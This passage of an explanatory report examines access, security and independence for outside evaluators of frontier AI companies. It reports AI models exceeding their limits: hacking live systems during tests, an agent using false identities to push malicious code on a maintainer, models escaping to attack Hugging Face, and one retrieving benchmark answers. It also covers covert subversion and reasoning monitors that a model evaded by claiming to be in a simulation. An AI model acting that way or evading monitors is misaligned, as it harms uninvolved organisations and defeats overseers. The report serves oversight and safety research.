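| Contact with staff | Has included interviews with researchers | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it | Pre-approved researchers |
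| Publication | No company veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports; information from employees needs OpenAI's attestation or independent confirmation | Transluce controls the report but can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined; METR can question it publicly | For confidential information, not for unfavourable findings as such; Apollo can explain the effect | For non-public information; Transluce can say if it meaningfully affected the conclusions |

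Apollo will assess four claims about "subversion", which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. The claims are that OpenAI's training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim is especially important because if subversive reasoning would go undetected, a record with no attempts is weak evidence that there were none.

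In the first of its two assessments at OpenAI, METR looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities and design experiments within the agreed access, using checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records. The second assessment would test OpenAI's monitoring again, but the agreement on it is only preliminary.

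Under its terms, Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides, but it can't refuse privately, because Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

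The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction in any of these agreements. An embedded evaluator's main advantage over an ordinary tester is the chance to study models that nobody outside can use. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests caught deception in released models but missed it in the internal one, it could tell the board committee but not the public. Under the same rule, Wijk and colleagues could hardly have published their account of the Hugging Face attack, since almost all the attackers were copies of an internal-only model. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in hiding what an unreleased model can do, but it could redact the model's capabilities and still let Transluce publish whether the safety tests worked.

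### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Under the published terms, OpenAI did not give these evaluators the access Altman had promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI can approve the evaluators' team members and choose which staff they can speak to. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

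Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack. Both restrictions make it harder to find problems that management doesn't know about. If three of the 200 people on a project know of a serious fault, and OpenAI approves 20 of the 200 at random for interviews, there is about a 73% chance that none of the three is approved. An evaluator who could search the team's Slack messages might find the fault without knowing whom to ask.

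OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

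The reply answers part of the criticism. A pilot with real checkpoints and training records provides far more access than outside testers usually get, and an evaluator who can request an interview isn't limited to the original list. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had pledged, or less than Anthropic had given METR a month earlier. Employees who want to report a problem may also stay silent if the evaluator has to involve the company before they can say anything of substance.

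Apollo's attestation rule for employees' remarks already protects OpenAI against leaks and mistakes in the public report, so OpenAI could let Apollo talk to anyone on the relevant teams without adding much to either risk. The remaining risk is that Apollo's staff would learn more secrets, and confidentiality agreements are supposed to cover that.

Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, considers the pilots valuable and the partners credible, and notes that no one was forcing OpenAI to do this. He still thinks the agreements appear to retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as supporting the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots plausibly meet that commitment, but finds it telling that OpenAI cited the accord and not the pledge.

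### Independence

An evaluator with excellent access may still have reasons to go easy on the company. Accenture has the clearest commercial conflict, because it has agreed to promote Anthropic's tools while its Faculty business evaluates Anthropic's models. According to Reuters, Faculty's planned work includes testing the models under attack and assessing whether they behave as intended. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, Accenture would be promoting a product that its own staff had criticised.

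Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also unusual because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which is some evidence that the firm values its independence.

Conflicts of interest like these matter less when the evaluator's job is to find faults for the company to fix. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably want to know about those faults, and a supplier that kept missing them would be of little use. The conflicts matter much more when a company cites the evaluator's findings to reassure the public, because the company could then benefit more from a lenient finding than from an accurate one.

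Transluce, like METR, takes no payment for its assessment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR can afford to work this way because it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its August 2026 funding update. But unpaid evaluators still depend on the company for future access. Wijk and colleagues took no fee for their work at OpenAI, yet their worry about future access still influenced their editing.

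OpenAI's power to approve Transluce's staff creates a similar pressure. Security screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but OpenAI can also screen for conflicts of interest, and it might be tempted to treat a prominent critic as having one. Transluce could reduce this problem by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected and the general reasons.

Transluce will use AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions, to describe the conditions it worked under. A standard form of disclosure helps readers compare evaluations, because they can easily overlook an undisclosed restriction. Disclosure doesn't make an evaluator independent, but readers who learn that the company chose the staff, limited the questions and removed the evidence will know how much to discount the report. Evaluations would be easier to compare if METR and Apollo reported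 their conditions under the same standard.

### What METR asked for in October

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR published proposals for how developers should let outsiders assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR divides the subject into three parts: alignment, control, and how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI. To assess alignment, outsiders would study a developer's internal incidents and consider whether training may have suppressed evidence of something worse. To assess control, they would examine whether internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught.

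METR wants access to code and infrastructure for experiments on unreleased models, comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. This includes the training code and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones. Evaluators may need to vary the training themselves to learn whether it suppressed evidence of misbehaviour. Checkpoints and monitoring records help, but they don't show what would have happened under different training.

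METR also proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI's terms for Apollo fall well short on interviews, because OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo interviews. Anthropic's terms seem closer to METR's proposals overall. Under them, METR has employee-level access and can dispute redactions publicly. That access excludes model architecture, so METR sees less than some employees do, though perhaps no less than the risk teams it works beside.

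### First results

METR's assessment of how much AI has accelerated research at Anthropic is the best early indication of what such access can produce. It was out by mid-November, after eleven weeks of work, so METR must have started before Anthropic announced the arrangement. Boise State Public Radio notes that the assessment drew public attention to the possibility that AI companies are getting close to automating their own research. Employee-level access gave METR a better answer, but the public still has to take much of it on trust because of Anthropic's redactions.

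METR and Redwood had already tried an embedded arrangement at OpenAI, in their three-week test of the company's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI accompanied the two researchers on site and that the devices it issued never left the premises. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities they found that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

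OpenAI received a 61-page report on this exercise, and the public got a broad summary more than two months after the work ended. The evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Apollo and Transluce have better terms on redactions, because both can explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Neither had published any findings by late November. Transluce's six-week pilot starts in early December and will run until mid-January 2027.

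## What each kind of access costs in security

A company that lets outsiders examine its models takes on up to four security risks. Someone may steal the weights. Rivals may learn how the company builds its models. A thief may take over an evaluator's account and use a version of the model without safeguards. The model may also attack real computers during a test and do damage. Each risk comes from particular kinds of access, so a good reason to refuse one kind may not apply to another.

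### Which access creates which risk

A thief has to reach the weight files or the systems that hold them to steal the weights. Evaluators who query a model through an interface, read documents or interview staff never have a copy. The clearest loss of weights through outside researchers happened in 2023. RUSI recounts that Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta could have avoided this by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting the researchers use them there.

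A rival can also partly copy a model without the weights, by training another model on its answers (distillation). OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have done this with large-scale automated querying. The alleged querying went through the interface OpenAI sells to customers, so denying evaluators access would not have prevented it.

Trade secrets can leak through training code, internal documents and conversations. Embedded evaluators create more of this risk than other outsiders. A company can't take back what they have learned, but that is also true of employees, who usually know much more. RUSI cites the case of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing secrets about the data centres where the company trains its AI.

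Evaluators usually reach a model with an API key, a string of characters that identifies their account to the company's servers. Anyone who steals the key has the same access as the account. A thief gains little more than free use if the key is for a released model with its filters on, but a version with its safeguards off may provide help with hacking or weapons that no customer could get. The company can end the thief's access by canceling the key, whereas it has no way to revoke access to stolen weights.

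A test can do damage only if the model can act. The danger is greatest in hacking exercises, where the model has tools, a target and often no filters. Reviewing a risk report doesn't create this danger. A company that runs a hacking exercise itself takes much the same risk, so only part of the risk comes from giving outsiders access.

### RUSI's analysis

RUSI's May 2026 paper is the most detailed public attempt to map these risks. Google supported it, and RUSI consulted 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. The paper covers closed models and evaluators outside government.

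RUSI lists seven kinds of risk. Model theft means getting a working copy of the model, and capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a company built a model to build a similar one. Model manipulation is a lasting change to the model, such as a hidden backdoor. A safety bypass gets round the safeguards without changing the model. The others are accidental exposure, credential compromise (the theft of passwords or keys) and access persistence, in which access continues after it should have ended. RUSI treats weaponisation, the use of a model to do harm, as a possible result of the other seven.

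It then rates each kind of access as high if an attack would be significantly harder without that access, and medium if the access helps but is not the main route. The table leaves out the low ratings.

| Kind of access | High risk | Medium risk |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model and reading its outputs | Safety bypass | Model theft; weaponisation; credential compromise; access persistence |
| Reading weights, activations or architecture | Model theft; accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction; safety bypass; weaponisation; credential compromise |
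| Changing weights, activations or safety controls | Model manipulation; safety bypass; weaponisation; access persistence | Model theft; accidental exposure; credential compromise |
| Settings and standing instructions | None | Safety bypass; accidental exposure; credential compromise; access persistence |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction; accidental exposure | Model manipulation; weaponisation; credential compromise |
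| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction; safety bypass; credential compromise |
| Tools and outside connections | Access persistence | Safety bypass |
| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise; access persistence | Model theft; model manipulation; weaponisation; accidental exposure |

RUSI considers the ability to change a model the most dangerous kind of access overall, and access to queries and test results the least dangerous. It also warns against treating black-box access as safe and white-box access as dangerous, because an attacker can use limited access to reach something more valuable. Good management of passwords and keys matters for every kind of evaluation.

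The ratings work better as a checklist than as a measure of security risk, and RUSI calls them "merely indicative". They don't account for how many employees already have the same access, so a company can't use them to estimate how much risk an evaluator adds. They also have no separate row for a version of the model with safeguards off, although this is one of the most common special requests. RUSI focuses on what people might do with access and largely sets aside misbehaviour by the model itself, which was the main security story in AI testing two months after publication.

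Besides shared terms for levels of access, RUSI recommends common standards for granting, securing, monitoring and withdrawing access. It says evaluators should request only the access a test needs, and that developers and evaluators should share information about incidents and revise the risk ratings as evidence accumulates. RUSI also says security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. This last recommendation is notable because a developer supported the paper, and developers could use a long list of risks to argue for refusing access.

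### The attacks on METR

METR (2026) disclosed on 31 August that attackers had targeted it twice that year. In March, attackers stole an API key from a researcher's personal cloud server. An app on the server was supposed to require a login, but a fault had silently turned that requirement off. Over three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 worth of computing credits that the model's developer had given METR. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive.

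METR was slow to notice partly because its normal work involves heavy use and strange error messages. It also wasn't paying for the credits, so it had no bill to alert it and no natural limit on spending.

In May, METR got a tip that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to be after money and may have wanted access to frontier models. They probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their credentials. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished test results. The database was meant to hold only material from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some outputs from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had probed the same part of the system in passing, but METR saw no sign that they had discovered the flaw, and it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

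This is METR's own account, though outside security consultants worked on the investigation. METR showed the post to several AI companies before publishing it and made minor changes to the wording.

The incidents support companies' worry that evaluators attract thieves. If the key stolen in March had given access to a model with its safeguards off, criminals might have had three weeks of unfiltered help. METR prevented this by keeping sensitive work separate from ordinary work. That separation failed in May, and METR was partly lucky that the person who found the flaw was honest.

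METR (2026) described its rules for confidential information in February. It sorts information into six levels, and only researchers working on an evaluation can generate or see an unreleased model's outputs. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New staff practise answering awkward questions, since even confirming that METR doesn't have access to a model can reveal something. METR also runs background checks on people it hires and restricts most services to approved devices.

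Some of these rules have drawbacks for the public. Staff may use only public information when they comment on AI companies, and outside official statements they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company is close to having a certain ability. This prevents leaks, but it also stops some of the best-informed people in the field from saying what they think. Strict separation also leaves fewer colleagues able to spot a mistake in an evaluation.

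After the March theft, METR clarified its policy on putting its keys and data on personal machines. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems, and set up alerts for unusual use of keys.

### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the live systems of three organisations during hacking tests in environments provided by the contractor Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew of the connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.

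Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped catch the error, and that either company could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. In one test, Irregular had also given a fictional target a name that matched a real website's address.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

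Anthropic (2026) later reported a fourth incident, from January, in a test built by the same partner. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. It then reran parts of the tests with altered evidence. Mythos 5 still took harmful actions when it was clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models were reckless and their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. In its view, isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented the incidents, but the open connection doesn't explain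 the models' behaviour.

Models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular emphasised that no model had escaped from a sealed environment. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company has no evidence that anyone breached its customers' systems or leaked their data. Those customers include the AI developers, so by this account the victims had no part in the testing.

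A mistake in the test environment can also spoil the result without harming anyone. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 retrieved the answers to a benchmark from GitHub, a code-sharing site, because the list of allowed sites was too broad.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, on seven models, with the developers' hacking filters switched off. In ten runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent, and these figures are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere.

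In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI had misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the exercise without exceeding its limits. Agents also misbehaved in runs with the correct instructions, so this can't be the whole explanation. AISI had not told the agents to leave real targets alone, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live. The behaviour began on 25 July. General security monitoring picked up suspicious traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

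Outside access contributed to these incidents to different degrees. AISI chose its own settings, so its incident depended directly on developers having given it unfiltered models. At Irregular, dividing the work between two companies made a misunderstanding possible. But OpenAI was running its own test when its models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, so keeping tests in-house doesn't remove the danger. Each case involved a capable model with reduced safeguards and a way to reach the internet.

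### How much risk a few more people add

As an invented example of how to estimate the risk of theft or leaks, suppose 3,000 employees can reach a secret and the company gives six outsiders the same access. The number of people with access rises by 0.2%. If each outsider is ten times as easy to compromise as an employee, the six add as much exposure as 60 employees would, a 2% increase.

More generally, if *n* employees have access all year, and *m* outsiders who are each *k* times as easy to compromise have it for a fraction *t* of the year, the added exposure is about

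*k* × *m* × *t* / *n*

The result depends heavily on how many employees already have the access in question:

| Invented case | Added exposure |
|---|---|
| 3,000 employees; six outsiders all year, as hard to compromise as employees | 0.2% |
| The same, but outsiders are ten times as easy to compromise | 2% |
| The same, but outsiders stay for only four months | 0.7% |
| 50 employees; six outsiders all year, ten times as easy to compromise | 120% |

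The 2% is a relative increase. If an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of compromising any given employee in a year, the chance of at least one success among 3,000 employees is about 25.9%. Adding the six outsiders for the whole year raises it to about 26.4%. A company with those numbers would reduce its risk much more by improving security for its own staff than by turning the evaluators away.

The last row of the table is closer to the case of model weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. The fewer employees have such access, the larger the share of the risk each outsider adds. The argument that six more people hardly matter is therefore much weaker for weights, which only a few employees can reach, than for internal documents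 that thousands can read.

The formula leaves out the evaluators' own organisation. The attackers who stole METR's key in March got it from a researcher with no sensitive access, who would not have been counted as an approved outsider. If evaluators take secrets back to their own systems, everyone who can get into those systems adds to the exposure. An evaluator that works for several companies is also a more attractive target, because one break-in could expose all of them. And attackers look for the easiest way in, so the risk could depend more on a single careless evaluator than on the average one.

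Outsiders can also make a company safer. METR's staff found weaknesses in the internal monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Fixing those weaknesses could easily remove more risk than a few visitors add.

The risk of tests doing damage depends more on the number of runs than on the number of people, because a rare failure can become likely when evaluators repeat a test thousands of times. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, a programme of 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of at least one such incident. The true risk varies greatly between tests, and four of the six harmful runs were attempts at the same exercise.

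### What the protections cost evaluators

Companies can reduce most of these risks without refusing access. RUSI lists technical, procedural and contractual protections for each category of risk. It assigns all the technical protections to developers, and most of the others jointly to developers and the third parties.

Company laptops keep secrets off an evaluator's own computers. They would help against an incident like METR's in March if nobody copied keys from the laptop to another machine. But evaluators may need permission to install their own tools, and the company may be able to see everything they do. Evaluators should be able to write critical reports on a different computer.

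On-site rooms give more protection, because papers and devices can stay in the building. They are useful for material such as training code, where a single copied file could be valuable. But evaluators can work only when the company lets them in, and they can't easily return to the data if they think of a new question after leaving. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, had only six days on site. For less sensitive material, a secure connection from the evaluator's office would save a lot of time.

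Vetting reduces the chance that an evaluator is secretly working for a rival or a foreign government. It does much less to protect an honest evaluator from a convincing fake email. It also takes time and gives the company a chance to exclude critics. An independent body could do the background checks and tell the company only whether someone had passed.

RUSI also suggests assessing an evaluator's security before granting access. This is sensible for organisations that will hold secrets, but it favours richer ones. METR can hire a security lead and pay for outside consultants, while a small university group may not be able to. If the group works entirely on the company's systems, the company could reasonably set lower security requirements.

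Logging helps a company spot a stolen account or an unusual pattern of queries. Spending alerts might have cut the three-week theft at METR to a few days. But a full log of an evaluator's queries also contains the test questions, which the company could use to prepare its next model for the same test. Records of which employees an evaluator contacted could also discourage employees from talking. The company could limit both problems by letting only its security staff see the logs, and only after an alert.

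With staged access, evaluators start with limited access and get more as they need it or as trust grows. RUSI recommends credentials that expire automatically, so that forgotten accounts don't stay open. But each new stage can mean another request and another delay, which may be tolerable in a four-month project but not for a team with four business days before a launch. A company that grants access in stages should also list what it holds, so that evaluators know what to request.

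RUSI also recommends contracts that require evaluators to destroy data when they finish. This limits what someone could later steal from their systems, but it prevents evaluators from rechecking a disputed result. The company could keep a sealed copy for that purpose.

Privacy-preserving computation lets evaluators analyze data or weights without being able to copy them. For example, a secure enclave is a protected part of a computer designed to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. Evaluators could run an agreed analysis on the weights inside it and take away only the results. In principle, they could also keep their test questions hidden from the company. But evaluators would have less flexibility, because they often decide what to look at next only after seeing something odd, and each new analysis might need approval.

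Another such method, differential privacy, adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether any one record was in the data. If *D* and *D′* are two data sets that differ in one record, the method guarantees that for any set of possible results *R*

Pr(result from *D* is in *R*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result from *D′* is in *R*)

In differential privacy, a smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 1.11. This could protect individual users' conversations while evaluators study general patterns of misuse. But a standard way to protect a simple count at that level adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14, so evaluators could hardly tell three serious incidents from none. The method also does little to protect a training recipe, which doesn't depend on any one record.

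None of these measures reliably stops a model from attacking someone during a test. To prevent such attacks, Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards to run hacking tests in a sealed environment, without internet access by default. Evaluators should check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, and tell the model which systems it may attack. A monitor should watch each run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds. The monitor needs to look at actions as well as reasoning. When Anthropic tried out new monitors that review the model's reasoning after a run, they failed to flag Mythos 5's behaviour because it claimed to be in a simulation.

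The practices address the mistakes that Irregular, Anthropic and AISI made and seem well worth the effort, but they take up evaluators' time. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents and had resumed them by 31 August. According to Semafor's source, Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

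Evaluators also lose some independence and realism. If a test of an unreleased Claude model needs internet access, Anthropic will now work with the evaluator to decide whether the test can be done safely. AISI had allowed internet access to find out what models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, which a sealed test may underestimate. Clear instructions about permitted targets make a test safer but make it harder to learn what a model does without stated limits. Evaluators can still study that in a sealed simulation, though the model may recognise the simulation.

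## How hard each kind of access is to win from companies

Good security removes one reason to keep evaluators out, but companies have others. Companies seldom announce that they have refused access, and evaluators who hope to get in next time have little reason to announce it either. The best evidence is therefore how many companies have agreed to each kind of access, on what terms, and what it took to get them to agree. On that basis, the kinds of access rank roughly as follows, from easiest to hardest to obtain.

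| Kind of access | Who has granted it | What it took | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a released product | Anyone can do it, though terms of service may forbid adversarial tests | An account | Good |
| Short tests before release | All five major American developers have agreements with CAISI; OpenAI and Anthropic also work with nonprofits | Mostly goodwill | Good |
| Safeguards-off version or raw chain of thought | OpenAI and Anthropic in several evaluations; Google and Meta let METR read raw reasoning in its pilot | Goodwill and confidentiality agreements | Fair |
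| Review of risk reports and internal tests | Anthropic repeatedly; OpenAI for gpt-oss | Goodwill, usually with control over redactions | Fair for Anthropic, thin elsewhere |
| Periodic assessment of internal models | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, once | Anonymity for sensitive details and a right to leave silently | Thin |
| Confidential answers about training | OpenAI and Anthropic | Specific questions, usually as part of another evaluation | Thin |
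| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack and public pledges by both chief executives | Thin |
| Activations and weights of a closed model | No known case by January 2026; probably Goodfire at OpenAI since then | A project mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Very thin |

The middle of this order is debatable. Four companies agreed to a periodic assessment and only two to reviews of their own evidence, which suggests that the periodic assessment is easier to obtain. But Anthropic has accepted reviews repeatedly, while METR has not yet published a second round of its periodic assessment pilot.

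The table also makes companies look more willing than they are, because it leaves out unpublicized refusals. Nearly all the deeper access comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Even at these companies, evaluators who already have a contract and access to an unfiltered model rarely get 20 business days to use the model.

Companies have granted access out of goodwill when it hardly changed their plans. Access that required bigger changes usually took pressure to obtain. For example, Anthropic promised the government earlier access after export controls had taken Fable 5 off the market, and both companies promised embedded evaluators within weeks of METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

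### Why companies refuse

Protecting trade secrets is the reason companies give most openly for limiting access. In October 2026, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. One said the precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring them from working at another company at the same time. The fear is reasonable when evaluators are embedded or receive information about training. It hardly applies when they test a nearly finished model through an interface, since customers will soon be able to do much the same.

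Delay matters to companies mainly before a release. A company may lose sales if it waits for results, and more if it has to act on them. It may also want to delay publication of the evaluators' findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but a finding that a company's monitoring was weak last spring need not wait for a repair. Delay is a poor reason to refuse periodic or embedded assessments, because they can continue regardless of the launch date.

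Deeper access also takes more staff time. Once a company has set up a tester's account, its staff have little more to do. Questions about training have to go to the people who did it, and they are probably busy with the next model. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI had to assemble transcripts repeatedly.

Legal risk is greatest for incident investigations, internal records and interviews. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, reported by ITPro, concerns the kind of incidents that embedded evaluators would examine. An evaluator's notes could help someone suing the company. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills that would let people sue developers over hacking by AI agents, which would give companies' lawyers another reason for caution. A legislature could stop plaintiffs from using what a company shows an evaluator,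 but victims might then lose evidence they need.

Any test whose results become public risks bad publicity for the company. Reuters notes that the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock-market listings, so an alarming report could be expensive. For the public, this is the worst reason to refuse access, because an embarrassing finding may be what people need to know. It is also hard to detect, since a company can call an embarrassing passage a trade secret. But a company that wants to protect secrets should be satisfied with narrow redactions, so a demand to approve the conclusions suggests that it is worried about its reputation.

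### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But the two people who spoke to Reuters said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict editorial control. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that demand. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices.

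Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that "seeking significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

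Reuters relied on unnamed sources, but neither reply contradicts them completely. Anthropic's right to approve reports by new evaluators is editorial control, and Amodei's statement made no exception for newcomers. OpenAI's denial covers approval of the full text, but a company can substantially change a report by deciding what in it is confidential. A contract Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but they cause more trouble in evaluations because the confidential facts are often the evidence for the conclusion.

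Reuters does not explain why Anthropic moved. Amodei's public promise must have made Anthropic's position awkward. Evaluators had also published minimum conditions in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The conditions include independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Shared conditions make it harder for a company to choose whichever evaluator asks for least.

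Publication rights may be easier to win than deeper access, since METR would see the same secrets whether or not Anthropic could veto its findings. But a formal right to publish doesn't remove all the pressure on evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost."

### The dismissals at OpenAI

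Shortly before these reports, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

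Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

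OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had found that all three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. OpenAI did not publish details of the alleged breach. In the same statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

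The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI added that the misconduct went beyond that, which suggests that contact with outsiders was part of its case. The public doesn't know what the researchers shared, so it can't tell whether they broke a reasonable rule or just did their jobs in a way that managers disliked.

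Either way, other employees may now be more careful around evaluators. Suppose ten people know of a problem and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it in an interview. The chance that at least one does is 97%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one mentions it drops to 40%. A company could then grant every interview an evaluator requests and still reveal much less. OpenAI could reduce the fear by writing down what staff may tell an approved evaluator and, when it disciplines employees, telling them exactly which rule they broke.

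Korbak and Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI still signed a new agreement with METR in November, though for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

### What the rules compel

Most of the access so far has been voluntary, at least in the United States. The main rules and proposals at the start of December 2026 were these:

| Rule or proposal | What it provides for | Status |
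|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Outside evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions; the European Commission can demand access | The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| June executive order | Government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Independent evaluation, without a method | Voluntary |
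| Illinois SB 315 | Audits of frontier developers | Audits start in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Annual outside audits | Not passed; under revision |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory review by the National Security Agency | Introduced on 10 November |

The EU has gone furthest. Companies that sign its code of practice agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators before release, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find a suitable evaluator. After release, they are to give some evaluators free access, including to the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

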